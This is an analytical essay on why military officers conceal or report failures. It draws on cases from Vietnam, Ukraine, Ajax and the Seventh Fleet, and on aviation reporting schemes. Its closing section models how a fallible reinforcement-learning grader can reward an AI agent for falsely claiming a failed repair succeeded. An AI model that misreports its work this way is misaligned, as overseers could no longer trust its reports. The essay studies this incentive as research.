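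These generals had helped to run the system they described, so their answers carry more weight than a lieutenant's complaint about his superiors. But a third of the generals did not reply, and those who did were looking back on a war that many of them had come to regret. "Often inflated" also does not show how large the inflation was. Kinnard later told the Washington Post that 61 percent had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is much stronger than the wording Jones gives.

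War on the Rocks has published an argument that the overall count of enemy dead was off by no more than 15 or 20 percent. Small infantry patrols had the most opportunity to inflate their numbers, but the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, for which officers made more cautious estimates. Others died where nobody could count them, which would have offset some of the inflation.

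If that is true, most generals could still have been right about the false reports. An accurate total does not show which units' numbers are false, and the Pentagon staff officer who marks down every company's readiness figure has the same problem. A general who used the counts to judge where the fighting was heaviest, or to choose which colonel to promote, could still have been wrong.

No investigator exposed the inflated counts the way Holmes exposed the missileers. Much of what is known comes from officers who spoke anonymously, including those who told the War College about body counts in 1970. Kinnard promised anonymity to the generals he surveyed, and because his survey named nobody, it could not lead to anyone's punishment. Westmoreland telephoned him several times to find out who had made a particular comment, but Kinnard refused to tell him. When Westmoreland later sued CBS for libel,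 the network subpoenaed the questionnaires, and Kinnard hired lawyers to fight the subpoena.

### Captured villages in Ukraine

Outsiders can check a claim to have captured a village more easily than a readiness rate. Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had taken two villages near the Ukrainian town of Siversk, Bilohorivka in May 2024 and Serebrianka in late October. Turan's *Russian general who faked victories sacked by Putin* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that maps the front, judged both claims false.

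In November 2024 Colonel General Gennady Anashkin, who commanded the Russian forces in that area, lost his post. Cyprus Mail's *Russia removes commander in Ukraine for misleading reports, war bloggers say* (2024) attributed the news to Russian media and pro-war bloggers and noted that there was no official confirmation. Rybar, one of the most prominent pro-war channels, said he was going to a military training centre and objected to the habit of having officers who had committed offences train others.

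The bloggers are useful witnesses because they want Russia to win and so have little reason to invent Russian failures, though they may have favourites and enemies among the generals. According to SOFX's *Russian commander dismissed amid allegations of false battlefield reports in Ukraine*, senior officials inspected the front and found that it did not match the reports. One blogger wrote that commanders had invited journalists to interview soldiers about victories in villages that Russia did not hold, and that the false claims had led to misguided assaults.

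Later Russian claims are also doubtful, but they may involve a different kind of deception. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian generals mislead Putin with false claims of capturing Ukrainian towns* (2025) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman as saying that on 30 November 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, and other commanders told Vladimir Putin they had captured Pokrovsk and Vovchansk. Russian bloggers scoffed at a similar announcement about Kupiansk. In UNITED24 Media's *Russian war bloggers accuse General Staff head Gerasimov of misleading Putin*, one of them wonders what happened to 18 Ukrainian battalions that the army had earlier declared encircled there. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's top general claims over 500 km² seized in Ukraine in January* reports that Gerasimov claimed Russia had seized more than 500 square kilometres in January 2026, while the Institute for the Study of War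 counted 265.

RBC-Ukraine and UNITED24 Media, both Ukrainian outlets, assume in their headlines that Gerasimov was deceiving Putin. The Institute for the Study of War argues instead that the Russian command exaggerates to persuade Ukraine and the West to concede land that Russia cannot take. If so, Putin may know the truth, and the announcements are propaganda aimed at foreigners, not attempts by subordinates to hide a failure from him. Siversk is the only case with much evidence from the Russian side that commanders misled their superiors.

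In April 2026 Russia claimed full control of the Luhansk region for the third time. The repetition alone does not prove the earlier claims false, because Ukraine retook a small part of the region in 2022, but the front there has hardly moved since. A source in the Ukrainian corps defending the area told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the corps still held its positions (*Russia claims full control of Ukraine's Luhansk region for third time*, 2026).

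Some of the most vivid evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and needs more caution. In Kyiv Post's *Declared 'Captured,' Still Under Fire*, Ukraine's Joint Forces Group accuses Russian generals of inventing successes "from scratch". The Security Service of Ukraine's *russian commanders lie to moscow about their 'victories' in Ukraine* presents an intercepted call, apparently from 2022, in which a Russian soldier tells his mother that his division reported a village captured three weeks earlier but is still fighting for it. He says the divisional commander will go to jail if they do not take it. The Security Service chose and published this recording to embarrass Russia, so it is weak evidence.

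If the call is genuine, though, the commander had trapped himself by reporting the village as captured. His safest course was then to make the report true, and his soldiers would have to attack whether or not the village was worth it. The Russian blogger who complained of misguided assaults near Siversk was describing something similar. It is unclear what would have happened to either commander if he had reported that the attack had failed.

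Ukraine also had this problem at Siversk. In December 2025 it dismissed the commanders of two brigades defending the town, after investigators found that they had reported troops in positions that were empty. Russian forces took the town against little resistance. This account comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military dismisses two brigade commanders after Siversk debacle*, which relies on three unnamed sources in Ukraine's forces. Ukrainian outlets have little reason to invent such a story, and the case makes it hard to blame false reports on anything peculiar to the Russian system.

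### Optimism about Ajax

Ajax is a family of armoured vehicles that the British Army ordered to replace reconnaissance vehicles more than 40 years old. The Ministry of Defence first expected it to enter service in early 2017. When the ministry awarded the manufacturing contract in 2014, it moved the date to July 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), but missed that date too.

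By then the vehicle's noise and vibration had become a danger to the soldiers testing it. A safety review published in December 2021 found serious failings. Forces News reported a minister's statement that doctors had recommended long-term limits on noise exposure for 11 people, four of whom had no hearing trouble before working on Ajax. News of injuries, as well as schedule problems, therefore had to get from the test track to the ministers funding the programme.

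The Ministry of Defence asked Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, to find out why information about problems with its Ajax armoured vehicle had been passed on so poorly. To encourage openness, *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review* promised that nothing witnesses told him would lead to disciplinary proceedings, except in cases of gross misconduct. That made it unlikely from the start that the review would lead to many punishments.

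*Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) made 24 recommendations. In his *2023 Speech on the Armoured Cavalry Programme*, Chris Evans, an opposition spokesman, read the House of Commons a passage from the review that describes reporting as "at times lacking, or unclear, or overly optimistic". The responsible minister, James Cartlidge, acknowledged that the review made difficult reading. But the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* reported that he stressed Sheldon had not found that anyone misled ministers or Parliament.

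Those two statements are compatible, because an engineer who sincerely reports that better seats will cure the vibration may be overoptimistic but isn't hiding anything. *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* (Markson, 2023) reports that Sheldon also found that fractious relations between the ministry's agencies made the safety problems worse. Such relations can cause a warning to get lost even if someone sends it promptly and words it clearly.

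Ajax is therefore weak evidence that people conceal failures because they fear punishment. Honest reporting would have further delayed the £5.5 billion programme and might have led to its cancellation, but there is little evidence that individuals expected to suffer for it. The Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, was optimistic too. In February 2023 he said that he had been determined to put the programme right and that "the remedies are in place", including better seat cushions and ear defenders. By November the ministry had completed half of Sheldon's recommendations and given officials more ways to raise safety concerns. These changes should help officials whose warnings were not getting through, but they should not be expected to correct forecasts that managers sincerely believe.

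### Warnings in the Seventh Fleet

In 2017 two destroyers of the US Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, collided with merchant ships. Seven sailors died aboard the USS Fitzgerald in June and ten aboard the USS John S. McCain in August. The Navy dismissed the fleet's commander, Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump to visit Pacific military command embroiled in controversy* (2017) noted that no commander of higher rank had lost his job over an operational matter since the attack on Pearl Harbor.

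After he retired, Aucoin wrote that he had explicitly warned Pacific Fleet, the headquarters above him, about the ships' training and maintenance problems. According to Splash247's *Retired Vice Admiral says US Navy knew of 7th Fleet's readiness issues*, he got no significant relief from missions and no extra resources. The Maritime Executive's *Aucoin* reports that he had recommended against many of the missions and explained in writing what training the crews would miss, but that his superiors often "overruled or ignored" his arguments.

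An admiral who has just lost his job has good reason to say that he warned people, but there is other evidence that Navy leaders knew of the problems. Jalopnik's *The U.S. Navy Faces A Reckoning After Two Disastrous And Embarrassing Collisions*, drawing on a Navy report, describes ships that went to sea for years with expired training certificates, under waivers from the chain of command. A waiver is a written admission that the crew has not met the standard, requested by the ship and signed by an officer who knows of the shortfall. Congress's auditors had written about the fleet's training certificates in 2015. ProPublica's investigation of the collisions found that senior Navy leaders had ignored years of warnings.

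The main problem was that the fleet was sending out ships with untrained crews, and people who could have stopped this had been told about it. Some captains may still have kept quiet about some problems. ProPublica also found broken radars and ships without enough skilled navigators, and nobody has shown that captains reported every fault.

It is easy to see why missions went ahead. Cancelling one would have had an immediate downside at a time when North Korea, China and Russia all looked more threatening, while the chance of a collision on any one voyage was small. Each ship that came home safely on a waiver also made the next waiver easier to sign.

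Aucoin's dismissal can be defended, since two other cruisers in the region had accidents the same year, and an admiral who believes his ships are unfit to sail can do more than write a memorandum. But Aucoin says he reported the problem, got no help, and lost his command when it killed people. Captains who expect to be ignored and then punished in the same way have less reason to report problems and may eventually stop.

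### What the officers stood to lose

The missileers, Leberman and the brigade commanders in Vietnam all had numbers that were too low. They were at risk mainly for missing a target, rather than for doing something wrong or admitting it.

| Case | What an honest report would have contained | What it was likely to cost | What was penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmstrom | A few wrong answers | A worse chance of promotion | Missing a target |
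| New River | Too few aircraft able to fly | Approval to produce the Osprey | Missing a target |
| Vietnam | Few enemy dead | Command of a brigade | Missing a target |
| Siversk (Russian side) | Villages not captured | Unknown | Unclear: the failed attack or the missed target |
| Ajax | A late vehicle that was injuring soldiers | Delay or cancellation | Unclear |
| Seventh Fleet | Crews not fully trained | Little, but it brought no help | The failure, after the collisions |

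A target can lead people to hide good work that falls short of it. A missileer who scored 97 percent knew his job, and nobody was going to discipline him for that score, but going unrewarded was penalty enough when he was competing for promotion.

In these cases it is hard to find anyone punished for the report itself, the practice that Reimer condemned, though it may have happened. Detecting it would require comparing how officers fared when they admitted a shortfall and when it came out some other way. Where everyone conceals, there are no honest reporters to compare. At Malmstrom, the distinction between punishing a failure and punishing the report of it hardly applies, because the test score was both. The Navy clearly punished a failure in 2017, but it did so after the warnings had gone up the chain of command.

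Some of the explanations come from people with a stake in them. Air Force leaders blamed the cheating at Malmstrom on a culture of perfection, and one reporter told Wilson that this sounded almost like an excuse. It does shift some of the blame from 79 officers to the culture. But the missileers had described the same pressure in interviews, and without it, it is hard to explain why officers who could reach the 90 percent pass mark would risk their careers for the last few points.

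These known scandals are a selected sample, too few and too unusual to show how often officers hide failures. A squadron commander who reported that only 40 percent of his aircraft could fly, received more mechanics and kept his job would not have appeared on CBS News. Neither would one who falsely reported 80 percent and was never caught. These cases became public because a drug investigator searched the right phones, a mechanic had a tape, or Ukrainian forces visibly still held a village. An officer who lies alone about something that leaves no record is much less likely to appear in an investigator's report.

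## What makes people in armed forces report failure?

People report failures when they expect reporting to harm them less than staying silent would. An armed force can therefore encourage reporting by reducing the harm to those who report, by making unreported failures more likely to be discovered, or both. Armed forces have long used most of the methods below, but the clearest evidence that they work comes from civil aviation and other civilian settings.

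### Protected testimony after a crash

After a plane crash, the pilot may be the only person who knows that he skipped a check or misread the altimeter. The US Air Force therefore runs two investigations of a serious crash. A safety board looks for the cause to prevent future crashes. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use confidential statements to discipline anyone. A separate accident board gathers its own evidence and publishes its findings, which commanders may act on.

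The promise protects only what witnesses say, not the underlying facts. Both boards get the wreckage, the flight data and the maintenance records. If a mechanic tells the safety board that he left a bolt loose, his commander cannot use that statement to punish him, but can still punish him if the accident board proves the same thing from the paperwork. Confessing does not add to the mechanic's risk of punishment, so the Air Force has made reporting safer without reducing the penalty for carelessness.

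Witnesses also have to believe that outsiders will not get their statements. In 1973 an Air Force pilot was badly hurt ejecting from an F-106B and sued the companies that made the ejection equipment. One of them, Weber Aircraft, demanded the confidential statements from the safety investigation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the government could withhold them.

It is hard to say how much the promise increases candour, because no air force has run a controlled comparison of crash investigations with and without it. Military accident rates fell in the decades when these boards operated, but aircraft and training also improved.

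### Confidential reports and the NASA model

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA's analysts remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the pilot as proof that he filed it.

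The FAA has agreed not to use these reports against the people who send them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The pilot must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years.

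This arrangement gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes, as well as making it safe to do so. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace does not know whether a controller noticed. If he says nothing and the FAA finds out, he may lose his licence for a while, but if he has reported the mistake he probably keeps it. He therefore has more reason to report when he is more afraid of being found out.

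The US Air Force's counterpart to NASA's system is the Airman Safety Action Program, which takes reports of errors and hazards that might otherwise go unrecorded. The program cannot have NASA's main advantage, independence, because the Air Force also employs, rates and disciplines the people who send the reports. Removing names is also less useful in a small unit, because if only one crew flew on a given night, everyone in the squadron knows who reported a mistake from that night.

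### Why more reports can be good news

In 2001, Denmark's parliament gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity for most reported errors, and made it an offence not to report. The country's air traffic service received 15 reports in the previous year and 980 in the first year of the new system. Errors cannot have risen 65-fold in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. Because the law introduced protection for reporting and punishment for not reporting at the same time, the figures do not show which change mattered more.

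Smaller increases are harder to interpret. Suppose a division has 100 weapons accidents a year and its soldiers report 20 of them. The general promises not to punish people who report, and the next year the soldiers report 40. They may have had 100 accidents again and become twice as willing to report them, or they may have had 200 and been no more willing than before. The count alone fits both explanations because it depends on willingness to report as well as on the number of accidents, which is also why Edmondson's better-run hospital units had more recorded errors.

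The general can tell whether soldiers are reporting more honestly or having more accidents by counting injuries they cannot easily hide, such as gunshot wounds. If reports double while wounds stay level, honesty has probably improved, but if wounds double too, he has a safety problem. He could also have auditors count the accidents in a few randomly chosen units and check what share the units had reported. If he does neither and marks down the units with the most reports, the number of reports will soon fall back to 20.

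### After-action reviews

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to learn from exercises. After a mock battle, the people who fought it discuss what they planned, what happened, why, and what they will do differently. A trained observer leads the discussion by asking questions, without delivering a verdict. Army guidance distinguishes the review from a critique, in which a senior officer tells everyone what they did wrong.

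At the National Training Center in California, visiting units fight a resident opposing force with weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets. Sensors record who shot whom, so a company commander who led his tanks into an ambush is almost certain to be found out. Admitting the mistake also carries fairly little risk there, because the opposing force usually wins and nearly every commander has a defeat to explain.

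Reviews of this kind improve performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefs raised effectiveness by about 25 percent on average. A study of Israeli soldiers learning to navigate found that those who reviewed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. Neither study measured whether people became more honest in the reports they sent to headquarters. A captain might talk freely in a review about an ambush that sensors have already recorded and still enter a false 100 on his training form the following week.

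### Just culture

All the protections described above need a rule for which mistakes they cover. James Reason, a British psychologist, gave the usual answer in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In a just culture, people can report honest errors without punishment, but everybody knows that reckless or malicious acts remain punishable. One way to tell them apart is the substitution test, which means considering whether another competent person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the person who did it is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

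In a just culture, the test for blame ignores how badly things turned out. Suppose two tired mechanics on 16-hour shifts each leave the same bolt loose, and one aircraft crashes while the other lands safely. Investigators would treat both mechanics alike and ask who scheduled the shifts, though this is harder to accept when someone has died.

British forces adopted the idea after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 men aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss, recommended a culture in which people report, treat one another justly and ask questions. He also recommended an independent regulator, and the Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

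The test's weak point is that the person who applies it may have a stake in the result. If a colonel decides whether his captain was honest or reckless, and the captain says that the colonel ignored his warnings, the colonel has a reason to choose "reckless". The policy will do little to reassure captains who expect this.

### Inspectors who do not depend on the inspected

An inspector raises the chance of discovery only if he reports what he finds. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the pollution limit. The factories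 then cut their pollution.

This is among the strongest findings in the field because the researchers assigned the factories at random and checked the reports against real measurements. Readiness is harder to measure than pollution, but an army could copy the design by choosing inspectors from outside the division, keeping the division's general from rating them, and sending a second team to recheck a few units without notice.

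### The sailor who lost a tool

Praise can make reporting a mistake benefit the person who reports it, rather than harm them. In the best-known example, a seaman on the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship's command sent all its airborne planes to land bases until the crew had found the tool, and the next day commended him at a formal ceremony on deck. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe made the story famous in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), and it goes back to a 1995 article by Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm, *The Arrogance of Optimism*.

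Thousands of other sailors learned from the ceremony what would happen if they owned up, which they would not have learned from a private thank-you. Because the ceremony followed an expensive interruption, it was also more convincing than praise for a report that cost the ship nothing. But this is one anecdote, without figures on how many lost tools sailors reported before and after. Losing a tool is also a forgivable mistake, and the crew would learn a different lesson if a commander praised a sailor for reporting that he had been drunk on watch.

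Chester Nimitz was forgiven for a failure he reported, though not praised for reporting it. Winkie's *Hegseth wants leaders like Gen. Patton* recounts that Nimitz was 23 when he ran the destroyer Decatur aground in 1908 after failing to check the tides. He reported it immediately. His superiors removed him from command, a court-martial convicted him, and he received a reprimand, but an admiral wrote that he was "a good officer and will take more care in the future." With 75 men aboard, he could hardly have kept the grounding secret, so his case is better evidence that a career could survive failure than that honesty saved it.

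### What Hegseth ordered in September 2025

On 30 September 2025 Hegseth addressed several hundred generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia. Olay (2025), in *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech*, reported that he promised to end the "zero-defect command culture", in which officers act "not to lose, instead of to win." In the Department of War's *Hegseth Says Promotions, Retention to be Based on Meritocracy, Not Quotas* (2025), he calls the wish for a blemish-free record "the worst of all incentives" and says that honest mistakes should not define a career. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

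In one of the orders in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025), Hegseth gave officials 45 days to revise the policy on adverse information. He wanted an allegation to count against an officer only if it was supported by at least a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely true than not. He also wanted to reinforce an existing ten-year limit on old material and to stop successive boards from considering the same item unless the law required it.

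Under another memo, inspectors general, who investigate complaints of waste, fraud and misconduct, would have seven duty days to decide whether a complaint was credible. They would then have to close it or open an investigation. A complaint made more than a year after the event would not count as credible without compelling new evidence. Inspectors general would update the complainant, the person accused and that person's commander every 14 days, and would keep records of people who complained repeatedly without credible evidence.

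Hegseth told the generals there would be "no more anonymous complaints". The ban is in his memo on discrimination and harassment complaints, which replaces anonymous reports with confidential ones. In that memo he also asked for a change to the rules of evidence that might give complainants some new protection by keeping what they tell equal-opportunity staff out of court. Some reporters thought the ban was in his separate memo on the inspector general, and the Daily Herald reported that he had ordered the inspector general to identify anyone who complained, but the inspector general memo contains no such order.

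Three memos that drew attention for other reasons may matter as much for honest reporting. One cuts mandatory training, and so addresses the impossible workload that officers described to Wong and Gerras. But in his memo on beards, issued the same day, Hegseth ordered units to train everyone annually in fitting a gas mask and to report completion rates. In the fitness memo, he told the services to record scores in evaluation reports, "not just pass/fail". Ranking officers by scores above the pass mark had encouraged cheating at Malmstrom.

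### What had changed by late 2026

The changes to complaints moved faster than those to officers' records. The table draws partly on the Department of War's *DoW Instructions*, an official list of standing rules with entries up to 31 August 2026.

| Order of September 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Drop extra reviews of adverse information that the law does not require | Hegseth rescinded the policy behind them the same day |
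| Revise the adverse-information policy within 45 days | The two main instructions on officer promotions had not changed since 2020 |
| Replace anonymous discrimination complaints with confidential ones | The Pentagon changed its instruction in March 2026, and the Army announced its own version in August |
| Cut mandatory training | The instruction on common military training had not changed since 2023 |
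| Raise fitness standards | The Pentagon issued a new instruction on 31 August 2026 |

The Pentagon can change a policy by memorandum before it rewrites the instruction, so an unchanged instruction does not prove that nothing happened.

The law also limits what Hegseth can do. Promotion boards for certain grades must receive "any credible information of an adverse nature" (GovInfo), and "credible" is a lower bar than the one Hegseth wants. Under the U.S. Army's (2025) rules on investigations, information can be credible before a preponderance of the evidence supports it. Congress left the detailed standards to the Secretary, which gives him some discretion, but ABC News' *'No more walking on eggshells'* (2025) pointed out that changes to how the military handles offences such as sexual harassment will be limited without Congress.

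A week before the speech, the Army had already acted on one of the complaints by letting commanders grant waivers so that soldiers under investigation could still be promoted or move to a new post. Task & Purpose's *Soldiers under misconduct investigation won’t see careers stall under new Army policy* (2025) reported that the waivers don't cover serious offences such as sexual misconduct and domestic violence. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, welcomed the discretion but wanted commanders to record their reasons in a database that others could review.

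In August 2026 the Army said it would end anonymous complaints of discrimination once it published a new regulation. Nieberg (2026) reports in *Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints* that soldiers can still report hazing, bullying and sexual harassment anonymously, because separate federal laws cover them. The Army also shortened the time soldiers have to complain and gave commanders more power to dismiss complaints.

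According to J News Network's *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), Hegseth went further on 6 October 2026, announcing that inspectors general would consider an anonymous complaint only if it alleged fraud, waste or abuse, or came with specific, credible evidence of major wrongdoing, unlawful conduct or a serious danger to the public. J News Network is a small Ohio outlet, so the exact terms deserve some caution.

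### The case for the changes

Even a complaint that fails can ruin an innocent person if it takes too long to resolve. Robert Capovilla, a former Army lawyer who represents soldiers, told Task & Purpose that his clients regularly miss courses or promotion boards while under investigation. He said that when they win and ask for their careers back, he has to tell them they can't recover the lost time.

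Winkie describes the case of Brigadier General Jonathan Howerton, who ran the White House Military Office. Employees complained about his leadership in January 2020. Investigators interviewed 39 people and reviewed more than 800,000 documents. Almost three years later, they faulted him for swearing, making a lewd gesture with a replica artillery shell, and putting a few official expenses on the wrong credit card. He disputed the findings. The Army gave him a verbal reprimand, but he had already lost his promotion because of the delay, and he retired.

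Some people also complain in bad faith. A soldier who faces punishment can accuse his commander of bullying to claim a whistleblower's protection or take revenge. The head of the Army's law school warned about this in 2020, before Hegseth took office. According to StratNews Global, one official who supported the inspector general memo said it could free investigators from frivolous complaints to work on more important ones. Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, disliked the memo's assumption that complaints were false or malicious, but said in Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) that quick assessments and regular updates could help.

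If commanders stop fearing baseless complaints, they may also admit real mistakes more readily, because a personal enemy in the unit could no longer use the admission against them.

### Safer to err, riskier to tell

Critics object that Hegseth is forgiving leaders' mistakes while making it riskier for others to report them. Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on two House committees, made this argument in a letter to him (House Oversight Democrats, 2025). They wrote that seven days may be too short for a fair assessment, that he had not defined "frivolous", and that mentioning prosecution for false statements in a passage about repeat complainants could frighten honest people into silence. They also warned that telling accused officers the next steps of an investigation invites them to retaliate, pressure witnesses or destroy evidence.

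Hegseth's critics also question his motives. President Trump had already fired at least 17 inspectors general across the government, according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). *What troops need to know about Hegseth's new memos for the force* (Babb, 2025) notes that when Hegseth signed the memo, the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating him over his use of the messaging app Signal. The reform may still be a good one, but his conflict of interest gives complainants less reason to trust it.

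The falsified records in the Osprey case at New River came to light because a mechanic sent an unsigned letter and a tape. The October 2026 rule, as J News Network describes it, would probably have allowed his complaint to proceed, since he alleged fraud and had a recording. Without a tape, a mechanic would depend on an official finding his unsigned account specific enough. In either case, under the 2025 memo, the squadron's commander would get updates every two weeks on what investigators planned to do next.

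Anonymous complaints have drawbacks, because an investigator cannot ask an unknown writer what he saw and an accused officer cannot point out that the writer holds a grudge. Pilots have sent NASA more than two million reports that are confidential but not anonymous, though they trust NASA because it has no power over them. In the British survey in Iraq, troops who gave their names reported less PTSD even though commanders would never see their answers, and a soldier complaining about his own chain of command has more to fear than those troops did.

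His fear is sometimes justified. In December 2025 the Department of War Office of Inspector General announced that it had substantiated an allegation of reprisal against a whistleblower at the Army War College. Subordinates can also use anonymous complaints to report people they might never accuse openly. The office's *Administrative Investigations* shows that in 2024, within three weeks of the first of three anonymous complaints, it opened an investigation of a major general who had commanded the American group assisting Ukraine.

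Weaker complaint channels can cancel out the effect of leniency towards mistakes. In the earlier model, cutting the penalty for reporting a failure from 10 to 7 was enough to make the captain honest when inspectors or informants exposed one hidden failure in five. If fewer people dare to complain and the exposure rate drops to one in six, the average penalty for hiding a failure is 6.7, which is less than the 7 for reporting it, so he goes back to hiding failures.

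### What the changes leave out

Even if Hegseth's orders work exactly as he intends, the captain with 103 trained soldiers out of 120 would gain almost nothing from the revised policy on adverse information, because honestly reporting 86 percent is not misconduct and would not normally become adverse information. It would reach a promotion board, if at all, as a second-best rating or a lukewarm sentence from his colonel. The memos do not address phrases such as "performs capably", which Winkie lists. Officers call these phrases "velvet daggers" because they ruin a career without giving the officer any right to contest them.

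Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told Winkie that the theory behind the reforms is sound, but he blames zero-defect culture mainly on evaluations and promotion boards. An officer who gets a second chance, he said, still has to compete in a system "where everyone else has a perfect record". Hegseth has commissioned a review of evaluations and promotions, which could matter more than anything he announced at Quantico.

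None of the memos offers an officer better treatment for reporting his own mistake than for having someone else discover it. Hegseth proposed punishing some failures less, which helps officers whether they report their mistakes or hide them. The FAA's waiver encourages honesty more because a pilot gets it only if he reports.

### The removal of the intelligence director

Officers also learn the risks of honesty by watching what happens to people who deliver unwelcome news. In June 2025 American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which analyses foreign military matters for the Pentagon, produced a preliminary assessment that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. When the assessment leaked within days, Trump rejected it, and the director of the CIA described much heavier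 damage.

On 22 August 2025 Hegseth removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon gave no detailed public explanation. Unnamed officials quoted in news reports cited a "loss of confidence", a standard phrase that could refer to almost any reason. The link to the Iran assessment is a reasonable inference from the timing and Trump's anger. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the administration was treating intelligence as a loyalty test. But Hegseth may instead have blamed Kruse for the leak, or wanted his own choice in the post. He also removed two admirals that day who had nothing to do with the assessment, and had already dismissed many other senior officers that year.

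If the assessment was the reason, Kruse lost his post for his agency's report on other people's bombing, not for a failure of his own. That would be true even if the analysts turned out to be wrong, because they had labelled the assessment preliminary and low-confidence. Analysts who expect trouble for an early, cautious estimate will wait until they know what their superiors want to hear.

Uncertainty about why Kruse left may itself do damage. Analysts can assume the worst, and the Pentagon has given them no other explanation. In September 2026 Frank Kendall, who ran the Air Force under President Biden, said that Hegseth had created a "climate of fear", according to PBS News' *Hegseth has created 'climate of fear' at Pentagon* (2026). Kendall is not a neutral witness, since he served in a Democratic administration. A survey of whether analysts had softened a judgement in the past year would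 be more informative.

### What an amnesty should not cover

Every remedy that protects people who report failures raises the objection that someone may escape deserved punishment. Cancian said Hegseth's changes might protect people who err in good faith, but asked, "Or is this just a way to allow abuses?" He worried about abuses partly because Hegseth, as a television host, had campaigned for servicemen accused of war crimes.

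The aviation schemes have had decades to work out where protection should stop. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included. Denmark excluded gross negligence from protection. An armed force should likewise refuse amnesty for cruelty to prisoners, sexual assault, theft and drunkenness on duty, however promptly the offender confesses. These are not errors a competent person might make on a bad day, and commanders should not be able to trade the victims' claim to justice for information.

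Amnesty should not cover lying in the report itself either. If a captain reports one weapons accident and leaves out a second, he should lose his protection for both. Otherwise he could report a minor accident to help hide a serious one.

A policy of protecting people who report failure should not keep a dangerous person in a dangerous job. A pilot who reports that he keeps misjudging his landings has done the right thing, but his commander should still stop him flying until he has retrained. He may experience that as punishment, a drawback of honest reporting that no policy can remove. The commander can reduce it by letting him fly again once he is safe and by keeping the episode out of his evaluation report.

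Some cases will stay hard. For example, a lieutenant might skip a safety check because his company is behind schedule, and a soldier might lose a hand as a result. If everyone in the company skips the check, the lieutenant is excusable under the substitution test because his peers would have done the same, but the soldier may disagree. Punishing the lieutenant alone would teach the others to deny that they skip the check too. It would be better to hold whoever set the schedule responsible, provided someone else runs the inquiry.

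## Does reinforcement learning punish an AI agent for admitting failure?

Reinforcement learning punishes an admission of failure only if the grader takes points off for it, and few developers would build such a grader on purpose. A likelier problem is that false claims of success sometimes fool the grader, so training favours them even though honesty carries no penalty. Even a grader that can't be fooled may make admissions rarer, since they occur only in failed attempts.

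### Three graders

The agent whose software repair fails can admit this, say nothing about whether the repair works, or claim that it does. A working repair would have scored 1, but the score for the failed one depends on the grader.

A perfect grader runs the software and ignores the report, so every failed repair scores 0. This is an outcome-only reward.

A fallible grader relies partly on what the agent says. It might be another model that reads the agent's summary, or a person too busy to run the software. An honest report of failure scores 0, but a false claim of success scores 1 if it fools the grader, which happens with probability *f*. If *f* is 0.1, false claims score 0.1 on average.

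A biased grader judges the repair correctly but takes off points, say 0.2, whenever the agent admits that it failed.

| Grader | Admits failure | Says nothing | Falsely claims success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallible (*f* = 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 on average |
| Biased | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the biased grader punishes an agent for reporting failure, like the commander who is furious with the captain who writes 86. The fallible grader is more like the commander who merely saves his best ratings for captains who write 100. The perfect grader is the only one that gives a failed attempt the same score whatever the agent says about it.

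The captain's calculation shows why a fallible grader is a problem even when it catches most lies. An agent misses out on 1 point whether it admits failure or is caught in a false claim, so R and D are both 1. If the chance of discovery is 90 percent, an agent that hides the failure misses out on 0.9 points on average, which is less than 1. Better checking narrows the gap but closes it only if the grader catches every false claim, because the penalty for getting caught is no larger than the penalty for confessing.

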